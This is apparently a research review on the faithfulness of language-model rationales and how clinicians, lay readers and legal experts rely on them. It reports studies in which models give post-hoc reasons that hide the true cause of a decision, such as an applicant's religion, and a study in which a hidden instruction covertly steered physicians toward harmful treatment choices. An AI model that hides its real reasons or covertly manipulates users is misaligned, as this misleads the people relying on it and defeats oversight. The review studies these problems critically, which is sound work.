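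Finally, the hospital may scan every patient before surgery. The scan catches the wrong diagnosis in time, even though it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The hospital could also discover the copying by running the model with and without the referral notes, but if it does this after the operation, the discovery helps only later patients.

The rate at which a model gives unfaithful rationales doesn't measure how often they cause harm. The least forthcoming model in Young's hint experiments left out about 60% of the hints it had followed, but a hospital couldn't use that figure alone to estimate how many patients would suffer. Barez and colleagues call the core problem "misplaced trust", which covers both the misstatement in the rationale and the reader's use of it. The setting determines whether the true cause of the model's answer would have mattered and whether anything else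 would have revealed it.

### What the reader wants to know

Whether the true cause would change a decision depends largely on what the reader is using the rationale for.

A doctor checking one patient's diagnosis often does not need to know what led the model to it. She needs an argument whose facts she can compare with the patient's records and whose logic she can follow. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. They accept that the explanation still helps the doctor verify the diagnosis, but they worry that such explanations encourage too much trust and can mask systematic errors.

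A model's textbook argument for one answer is a poor guide to what it will do with the next patient. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compare the problem to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams until a case depends on a subtle finding in a heart tracing. A teacher could predict that failure only by knowing about the memorised rule. Bolla and colleagues asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then removed each concept from the question. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, and the share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). The models may still have used the other concepts, since the remaining findings may have been enough to support the same answer. But a doctor who expects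 the answer to change whenever a cited finding is missing will usually be wrong.

Someone looking for a fault also needs to know what caused the system's behavior, but only in the part under suspicion. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* argues that explaining a system's entire decision process is generally neither feasible nor necessary, but is essential when someone has to locate a failure in a specific part. An engineer investigating why a car didn't brake needs a correct account of what the vision system detected, but not of why the car chose that road.

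Bias is a pattern across many decisions, so even a faithful rationale for one decision gives an auditor only a lead. If the rationales are unfaithful, an auditor might read a thousand sound arguments that never mention race and wrongly conclude that race played no part in the decisions.

Someone contesting a decision needs to know what to challenge. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's address, but its rationale cites her debts. She pays them off, applies again and is refused again. According to the article on Brazil, an explanation should cover the main factors, the decisive factors or the reasons for divergent results, and this rationale gets the decisive factor wrong. If the bank miscalculated her debts, she can still prove it and demand a new decision without knowing the true cause. Where the law treats the written reasons as the basis of the decision, as it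 may with a judge's ruling, a sound argument may be all that a person can demand.

An investigator deciding whether the surgeon acted reasonably needs to know what rationale she read, whether or not it was faithful. But the investigator needs to know what actually caused the model's output to decide whether the developer built a defective model or the hospital was careless in feeding it referral notes. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports concerns that opaque systems could make it harder to assign moral responsibility and legal liability. A false rationale could make this worse by directing suspicion at the wrong party. In the example of the misclassified cyclist, an investigator who believed the driving log might blame the company that made the sensors.

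### How much a convincing rationale should raise confidence

Checking a single output is the use that depends least on faithfulness. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much a reader can gain from it. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time, and that its rationale convinces the doctor in 95% of the cases where it is right. What she learns from being convinced depends on how often the rationale also convinces her when the model is wrong. Call that share $w$. By Bayes's theorem,

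$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convinced}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.95}{0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times w}$$

In 1,000 cases, the model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

| $w$ | Right and convincing | Wrong and convincing | Chance that a convincing case is right | Chance that an unconvincing case is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 855 | 80 | 91.4% | 69.2% (45 of 65) |
| 30% | 855 | 30 | 96.6% | 39.1% (45 of 115) |

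If rationales convince her in 80% of the cases where the answer is wrong, reading a convincing one should raise her confidence only from 90% to about 91%. If they convince her in 30% of those cases, her confidence should rise to about 97%. If they convinced her in 95% of those cases, the same rate as for right answers, her confidence would have no reason to move from 90%.

The unconvincing rationales are more informative. Suppose the doctor re-examines every patient whose rationale doesn't convince her. With $w$ at 80%, she re-examines 65 patients and could correct 20 errors. With $w$ at 30%, she re-examines 115 patients and could correct 70.

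The reader's ability to check the argument lowers $w$ from 80% to 30%. An argument for a wrong diagnosis often contains a mistake, such as a fever that the patient never had or a rule that no textbook supports, and a doctor who knows the patient and the medicine has a good chance of finding it. The patient might find nearly all of the same text convincing. Faithfulness does not appear in the formula, but it can still help indirectly. If the rationale shows that the model copied the referral note, the doctor has an easy reason to doubt the diagnosis. She loses that reason if the model writes an argument to fit the diagnosis instead.

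Savage and colleagues found errors in 18% of GPT-4's rationales for right answers and 65% of its rationales for wrong ones, which suggests that a doctor could use the rationales fairly well to judge the answers. A doctor who spotted every false statement and found every other rationale convincing could go from 90% to about 95% confidence in an answer after reading a convincing rationale, though a real doctor would miss some of the errors.

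*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect AI models that read them. Fourteen models were shown an image, such as a medical scan or chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and were asked whether the answer was correct. Without a justification, the models accepted on average 77% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. Adding a plain written justification raised these rates to 87% and 70%. If 90% of the proposed answers had been right, as in the invented example, an accepted answer would have been right about 92% of the time with or without the justification.

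Cai and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the models accept answers more readily but didn't clearly change, on average, how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Generic text that only looked like an explanation didn't raise acceptance, so the models were responding to the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers with explanations, which suggests that some readers can benefit. On a separate set of images, though, Luna also accepted answers too readily.

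### A cause that leaves no trace in the text

Checking an argument helps only if the hidden cause has produced a flaw the reader can see. A study of loan decisions shows how a hidden cause can leave no visible flaw.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as hiring screeners, loan officers and university admissions officers. A separate model read some of the applications, proposed attributes that might influence the decisions, and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. The researchers flagged an attribute as a hidden bias if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the models cited it in their reasoning in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Repeating the attribute without using it as a reason didn't count.

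Two loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved one and rejected the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both rationales, but treated the ratio as too serious to overcome in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It cited religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

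A loan officer who reads either rationale will find the debt ratio copied correctly and a judgement that a reasonable lender could make. There is no exact rule for how much debt is too much for a creditworthy applicant, so religion could determine the decision even if every sentence in the rationale is true. The officer could notice this only by seeing both versions of the application, but real applicants file just one.

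The models gave one response to each version, so chance could explain the flip in any single pair, and only the average over 2,500 applications points to religion. The effects were also small, and about a third of the flagged biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, including some that an employer might defend, such as a preference for candidates who speak Spanish. Still, a bank that makes a million decisions a year would apply a shift of 3.7 points to many people, and its loan officers could read every rationale without finding it.

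### If the model is accurate, does the reason matter?

Some critics think the demand for explanations is misplaced, at least in medicine. Hatherley and colleagues quote the ethicist Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. London argued that any preference for less accurate models puts patients at risk, and called a blanket preference for simpler ones "a lethal prejudice". *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

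In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues made the narrower objection that explanations can help people understand a system in general but not judge an individual case, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the patient in front of them, so they fall back on intuition.

Applied to written rationales, the objection implies that people should ignore the text and rely on the model's past accuracy. This is sometimes good advice. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, deferring to the AI is sensible, even though it will occasionally turn out badly. But past accuracy is only an average, so a doctor may know that 10 of the next 100 diagnoses will probably be wrong without knowing which ones. Fok and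 Weld also point out that a policy based only on past performance can't make the person and the AI together more accurate than the better of the two.

An accurate model can also lead to a bad decision if it predicts something other than what the decision depends on. One neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there kept more of them alive. The prediction was accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. A defender of London's view can reply that the hospital should have tested the model for that decision. That is fair, but someone who knew what the model had learned about asthma would have seen the need for the test much sooner.

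Hatherley and colleagues reply that better diagnostic accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients, because outcomes also depend on how doctors respond to the system. If doctors distrust a model they can't understand, they may not use it. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a "false dichotomy", since developers can do both, and an explanation may lead them to discard a clinically implausible model before an expensive trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail.

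These are good reasons to want models that people can understand, but they don't support relying on an unfaithful rationale. Hatherley and colleagues themselves criticise after-the-fact explanations as approximate and often very incomplete. Cinà and colleagues reply to Ghassemi that the problem mostly concerns images, where a highlighted region doesn't show what the model recognised there. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. A written rationale such as "glucose is high" also has a clear meaning, but it doesn't show whether the model used the glucose level, just as a highlighted region doesn't show what the model recognised.

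London's objection to trading accuracy for a simpler model also applies less here, because written reasoning usually makes a language model more accurate. A hospital can keep the more accurate model and still tell its doctors how little weight to give its written reasoning.

Another version of the objection is that people invent reasons too, and no one refuses to consult a colleague for that reason. Barez and colleagues offer three replies. Institutions can question people in critical jobs and check their answers against documents and licensing records, training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain. The first reply is the most useful because it suggests that a hospital could check a model's account against other evidence, as it would a staff member's. The third shows only that a higher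 standard might be achievable, and few hospitals can inspect the internals of the models they use.

### Does it matter where a good argument came from?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that for a single isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. Similarly, a mathematician can accept a proof without knowing how anyone found it, because the theorem is true if every step is valid.

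Their main example is a maze in which an AI reports that a route to the exit exists and draws it. A person might have needed a long time to find the route, but can check it in seconds by tracing it with a finger. The check works whether the AI found the route by searching or by luck. Many hard computing problems also have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check. Conversely, a faithful explanation may be useless for checking. The weights of a large linear model specify exactly how it works, but no doctor could use them to verify a diagnosis.

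Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a gain that clearly came from the explanation. However, the classification was Fok and Weld's own, and the distinction isn't obvious. For example, they classified written rationales for trivia questions differently from those for logic questions.

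The argument seems right for a single answer. Its weakness, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, is that few decisions in medicine, lending or law come with anything like a proof. A variation on their maze shows why. The maze has three exits, and the AI is asked which is nearest. It names one and draws the route to it. The person can confirm that the route is valid but still doesn't know whether another exit is closer, so Fok and Weld expect the drawing to help little. They think showing the shortest route to each exit would help.

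A diagnosis is usually a question of this second kind. The symptoms may fit appendicitis well but fit a kidney stone better, and an argument for appendicitis can be sound in every line without considering kidney stones. Similarly, in the loan decisions there were respectable arguments for both approving and rejecting the application, and checking either one could not establish that it was the stronger. A hidden cause can influence which argument is chosen, whereas a valid proof leaves no such choice about whether a theorem is true.

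Fok and Weld also limit their claim to decisions about individual cases, and say that faithful explanations may well be useful for debugging a model or predicting how it will generalise. For such decisions, they discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. A loan officer using such a system would see the cases for approval and rejection side by side and could tell that the decision was close. She would still have no way of knowing that the applicant's religion had been the deciding factor when the model had to choose.

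## How doctors and other readers respond to written rationales

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experimenters measure it mainly by how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice ($w$ in the earlier probability example is a rate of accepting wrong advice). Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. If a rationale raises both acceptance rates equally, it makes people more compliant without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

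Most studies also report final accuracy, the share of decisions that people get right in the end. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 90% of its right diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones. The doctors accept 72 right diagnoses and reject 14 wrong ones, but they must then find the right diagnosis for those 14 patients themselves, so their final accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 86%.

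A doctor who agrees with a model also may not be relying on it, because they might have made the same diagnosis alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore favours comparing people's decisions on each case with and without AI support. The order matters, though, because clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics.

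### Radiologists and three kinds of AI output

The strongest evidence that written rationales help doctors comes from an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each radiologist the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

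The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the radiologists to work without AI. The rest saw output, including errors, from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. One group of 24 got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A group of 30 got a differential diagnosis, here a list of the five most likely conditions with a short justification for each. The last 23 got a chain-of-thought that led to a single diagnosis.

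| Output | Cases GPT-4 got right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% or 90% | 25% or 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% or 88% | 63% or 80% |
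| Chain-of-thought | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% or 94% | 30% |

The last two columns show how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first one on its list when it gave several. Two figures appear where the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

Radiologists who read a chain-of-thought scored 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 9.7 points higher (3.2 to 16.3) than those who saw a list. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and computer skills, the lead over the group without AI remained, at 15.1 points, but the leads over the other two formats fell to 7.0 and 3.9 points, and neither was statistically significant.

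Spitzer and colleagues think the chain-of-thought helped because radiologists could inspect the reasoning and override GPT-4 when it was wrong. That fits the comparison with the lists, but not the comparison with the diagnosis that had little or no explanation, because radiologists in those two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the chain-of-thought contained an error (94%) than when it was correct (91%). If they had been checking the steps closely, the errors should have deterred some of them from accepting the diagnosis.

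Part of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 cases right with a chain-of-thought and 15 without. When the researchers adjusted for this in a regression, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with a chain-of-thought as with little or no explanation. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 performed the same in every format, though they point out that this removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. GPT-4 alone also did better than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists could have gained simply by trusting it more.

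The results with the lists weaken the hope, raised by Fok and Weld, that seeing several options would help people decide. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions can look complete, so doctors stop considering others. The lists also put a wrong diagnosis first in 7 of the 20 cases.

In this experiment, radiologists who saw rationales made better diagnoses and were no more likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The groups were small, 42 of the 156 people who agreed to take part didn't finish, and no real patients were involved. No one tested whether the chains of thought were faithful. GPT-4 may have written some of them to fit a diagnosis it had reached another way, though even those could have reminded a radiologist of a relevant finding.

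### What lay readers accept and what they miss

People who can't check an answer have less to gain from a rationale. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

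| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that raw reasoning leads people to accept answers whether or not they are right. They also recommend giving arguments on both sides, and people shown such arguments accepted wrong answers least often. That may be good advice, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could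 easily be due to chance.

The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the argument written afterwards and 56.5% of the time for the raw reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the later argument, so it could not have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer.

Readers are also poor at noticing what a rationale leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read a model's moral judgement of an illustrated scenario, with a chain-of-thought in which the researchers had sometimes planted an error. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% said yes if it contradicted itself, 66% if it included an invented detail, and only 39% if it skipped an important premise or step. About 16% reported an error in reasoning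 that had none, so perhaps only a quarter of readers noticed the omissions. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the model or trusted it.

The omissions that Park and colleagues planted left a gap in the argument, but an unfaithful rationale can omit the real cause and leave no gap, as in the loan decisions that depended on religion. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites work by Levy and colleagues reporting that people struggle to work out which parts of the reasoning led to which, even when all of it is available.

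### When doctors follow bad advice

According to Columbia DBMI, physicians use an AI's explanation to check their thinking, while laypeople are more likely to adopt it as their own. A preprint from October 2026 shows that this check can fail badly.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care, from 42 countries. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on cases in that field with a conversational model's help. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Experts determined by consensus which options were correct or harmful.

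Across 2,485 decisions, the share of harmful decisions rose from 2% with the first set of instructions to 49% with the second, and the share of correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. The second, harmful set led 190 physicians to make at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 under the first. Of those 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering, and experience gave no clear protection.

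The harmful advice came from a hidden instruction, so any medical argument that left out the instruction was unfaithful. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the arguments, because physicians might have followed much of the same advice if it had come with no reasons or with honest but mistaken ones. The 49% is also a poor estimate for ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to cause harm. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 had no such instruction, and doctors followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a chain-of-thought.

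Doctors can also rely too much on an AI that gives no reasons. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw the outcome after every decision, so they could have discovered this. Yet they gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

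In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it can be reasonable to defer to a classification system when treating an unfamiliar disease, and doctors in practice would have far more information than a label. Still, the doctors in the experiment saw evidence against the labels and mostly failed to use it. A study of rationales therefore needs a group that gets the AI's advice without a rationale. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether people followed the AI because of its reasons or would have followed it anyway.

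Researchers used image models to study how doctors respond to AI explanations before doctors had much access to written rationales. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in *JAMA* in which clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with help from an AI model, sometimes a deliberately biased one. The model's explanations, which highlighted regions of an X-ray, did not clearly protect clinicians from the biased advice.

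### Lawyers, judges and drivers

There seems to be no comparable experiment with practising lawyers or judges. *Judge AI* (2026) had a language model decide cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and found that the model followed the law more accurately. It compares only the decisions, so it can't show how a judge would respond to the model's reasoning. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. The worst, Meta AI, gave confident but wrong answers in 31.7% of cases. The study also examines whether law students notice such errors, but students have less experience than the lawyers who would use these systems.

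*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that lawyers and judges are especially prone to overreliance. It bases this on general psychology and on incidents in which lawyers filed documents citing cases a chatbot had invented. Those incidents show that overreliance happens, but not how often it happens or whether a written rationale makes it more likely.

The closest experiment in law is older than today's language models. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender, among other things, to predict whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. They generated an explanation that closely reproduced the model's predictions but replaced race and gender with factors that people find acceptable, such as previous time in jail. This is possible when those factors correlate with race and gender. Experts in law and criminal justice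 were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing its actual rules.

That is strong evidence that an unfaithful explanation can hide a reason for distrust. But the experts were deciding whether to trust the model in general, and the explanation was a list of rules. A judge who reads a rationale about one defendant has a different task and can compare the rationale with the case file.

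None of these experiments involved safety drivers or the engineers who read driving logs. A study of engineers would do better to measure how often they find the real fault, and how long they take, with and without the written reasoning. Acceptance rates would make little sense here because a log contains no advice to accept.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare faithful written rationales with equally plausible unfaithful ones, so it is unknown how much faithfulness itself affects people's decisions. Three studies come fairly close to making this comparison.

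Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to sort tweets into offensive and inoffensive with help from a program that highlighted words. The faithful version highlighted the words that had determined its prediction, while the unfaithful one highlighted words at random. When the program was right 76% of the time, the random highlights lowered trust, but this may have been because they looked senseless. Papenmeier and colleagues called for a test with explanations that look meaningful but aren't faithful.

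In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) instructed a language model to lie about its reasoning, and readers reported less trust in its answers on a ranking task. The instruction may also have made the model's explanations less convincing, and the researchers assume that the explanations the model writes without it are faithful.

Li and Yin tested whether false explanations of an AI's predictions could steer people's decisions. Participants made judgements such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and were shown an AI's prediction with scores for how much each factor had contributed to it. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict how people respond to such scores, then searched for false scores that would push people towards a chosen decision. The AI's predictions stayed the same, and the false scores still supported them. In an evaluation with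 almost 1,200 people, the false scores made errors more unequal between men and women when people guessed incomes, and between Black and white defendants when they predicted reoffending. Participants rated the false scores about as transparent and useful as the standard ones.

When Li and Yin searched instead for scores that would lead people to the decision most likely to be correct, accuracy improved on three of the four tasks. So an explanation can help people without being faithful. But the researchers optimised the false scores to influence people, and an ordinary unfaithful rationale may be much less effective at that. They also used columns of numbers rather than written arguments.

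A cleaner experiment faces two obstacles. First, researchers have to know which rationales are faithful, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the conclusions of the available tests can vary between tasks and models. Second, a faithful rationale may be less plausible because of what it discloses. For example, "The referral note says appendicitis" is a weaker argument than a page about symptoms. If researchers reworded the two until doctors found them equally convincing, they might remove the warning whose effect they wanted to measure.

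A possible solution is to use both kinds of text for both kinds of case:

| | Rationale cites the symptoms | Rationale cites the referral note |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms determined the diagnosis | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Referral note determined the diagnosis | Unfaithful | Faithful |

To fill in the rows, researchers would change the note and the symptoms separately, run the model again each time, and keep only the cases in which one change altered the diagnosis and the other did not. For every case, they would write one rationale citing the note and another citing the symptoms, matched for length and tone. Each kind of rationale would be faithful as often as it was unfaithful, so if doctors found symptoms more convincing than a note, that would affect faithful and unfaithful rationales equally. For rationales written by the model itself, researchers could use the test in *A Positive Case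 for Faithfulness* (2026), which measures whether reading an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

A doctor can't tell from the text whether a rationale is faithful, but its faithfulness can affect whether she takes the right next step. The experiment could also let her order one check, either a scan or a fresh examination of the symptoms. If the note was wrong in some cases and the recorded symptoms were wrong in others, a faithful rationale would direct her to the check more likely to reveal the error. Two more groups, one given only the AI's diagnosis and one given no AI help, would show whether either kind of rationale was better than none.

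If faithful rationales did not improve final accuracy even under these favourable conditions, it would be hard to argue that doctors need them for individual diagnoses. Testing whether they help auditors and engineers would require a separate experiment, in which each participant reviews many cases and tries to find a hidden fault.

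## Whether the stated findings drive a model's diagnosis

The experiments on doctors rarely checked whether the rationales were faithful. Other researchers have tested the models themselves.

One exam question describes a 6-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair. Some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. A model cited the infections, the colouring and the blood cells in its rationale, and called the blood cells the key clue. That rationale is faithful only if the blood cells had the most effect on the model's answer. If the model had also rejected another option, such as leukocyte adhesion deficiency, the reason it gave would have to be its actual reason for doing so. If the prompt had included a colleague's guess, the model would have to disclose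 any effect the guess had on its answer.

Researchers have tested the effect of cited findings and outside influences several times, but have rarely tested the reasons models give for rejecting a diagnosis. Most of these tests use multiple-choice exam questions, which make it easy to see whether an answer has changed. Real patient notes are longer and messier, and they don't come with a list of possible answers.

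### Removing the findings a model cites

The boy's case comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and support each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they counted the step supported by that quotation as causal.

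Only 10% to 12% of the steps were causal by this test. Afolabi and colleagues think the rationales were often post-hoc rationalisation, though they do not call this proof.

The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the low figure makes it seem. The researchers removed text from the question, not from the reasoning, and the model then wrote new reasoning from what was left. The experiment can therefore show whether the answer depends on a finding, but not whether the model used the sentence it wrote about that finding. The removals can also be incomplete. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in the boy's case, the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

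*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) raises the familiar objection to ablation that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that duplicates information still in the question.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing findings improved answers more often than it harmed them, which would be strange if the findings mattered. They base this on two rates. The "damage" rate is the share of removals that made a right answer wrong, and the "rescue" rate is the share that made a wrong answer right. But the models got most questions right, so the two rates apply to very different numbers of questions. Multiplying each rate by its number of questions gives the average effect of a removal across all 100:

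| Model | Right at first | Damage rate | Right answers lost | Wrong at first | Rescue rate | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 4.6 | 8 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 9.5 | 14 | 14% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 8.0 | 11 | 22% | 2.4 |

After the removals, each model therefore lost roughly two to five times as many right answers as it gained. Accuracy fell to 90% for ChatGPT-5, 78% for Claude and 84% for Gemini. (The paper's text gives Claude's fall as 1 point, but its table gives 8, which fits the rates above.) The rescue rates are very uncertain because they rest on only 8 to 14 questions per model. A model probably has low confidence on the questions it gets wrong, so some of those answers might have changed on a second try with nothing removed.

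### Accuracy, consistency and agreement between models

Bolla and colleagues found that similar removals changed right answers less often than wrong ones. They also looked at whether a model gives the same answer every time and whether different models agree, either of which a hospital might take as evidence of good reasoning.

Bolla and colleagues asked each model each question ten times. The more consistent a model's answers to a question were, the fewer of its cited concepts changed the answer when removed (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9% on average. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, agreed on 94% of answers with about the same overlap. The researchers conclude that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading guides to faithfulness.

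Random variation could explain much of the result for consistency. If a model gives its usual answer to a question in seven runs out of ten, two runs of the unaltered question will differ at least 42% of the time. If the removals involved the same randomness, many would seem to change the answer when they had no effect. On the questions that MedGemma answered least consistently, the answer changed after 90% of removals, which looks more like random variation than careful use of nearly every finding. The same problem could make wrong answers look more faithful than right ones, because models tend to answer hard questions less consistently.

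The low overlap between models is also less striking given how much a single model's answers vary. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, so two models that share 9% of their concepts are about as similar as one model is to itself. Differences in wording may explain part of the low overlap, if "cleft palate" and "congenital dysmorphic features" count as different concepts.

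Despite these objections, a hospital that wants to know whether the cited findings produced a model's diagnosis still has to test that separately. Consistent answers from one model, or agreement between two, are evidence about the diagnosis, but they don't show how the model reached it. A model can give the same answer ten times because it has learned a shortcut, and two models can learn the same shortcut from similar training text.

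Bolla and colleagues also advise particular caution about explanations based on symptoms. Removing a cited symptom changed the answer 19% of the time, compared with 32% for anatomical findings. But exam questions often list several symptoms of the same illness, so the model may still reach the same answer from the remaining ones.

### Changing a finding and reading the new rationale

An experimenter can learn more by altering a finding and reading what the model writes. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, collecting about 364,000 responses from 14 models to questions from four medical benchmarks. They changed one question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote that the condition was "also known as acute mountain sickness" and recommended the same drug as before.

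The main result covers edits that changed the patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition, or negated a finding (for instance, from "reports fever" to "does not report fever"). The averages below are for the 11 models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could read. Two of the four figures were calculated by subtraction from those they report.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
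|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. They identified mentions by searching for the new words. A model that judged meaning instead gave a similar figure, 74.3%.

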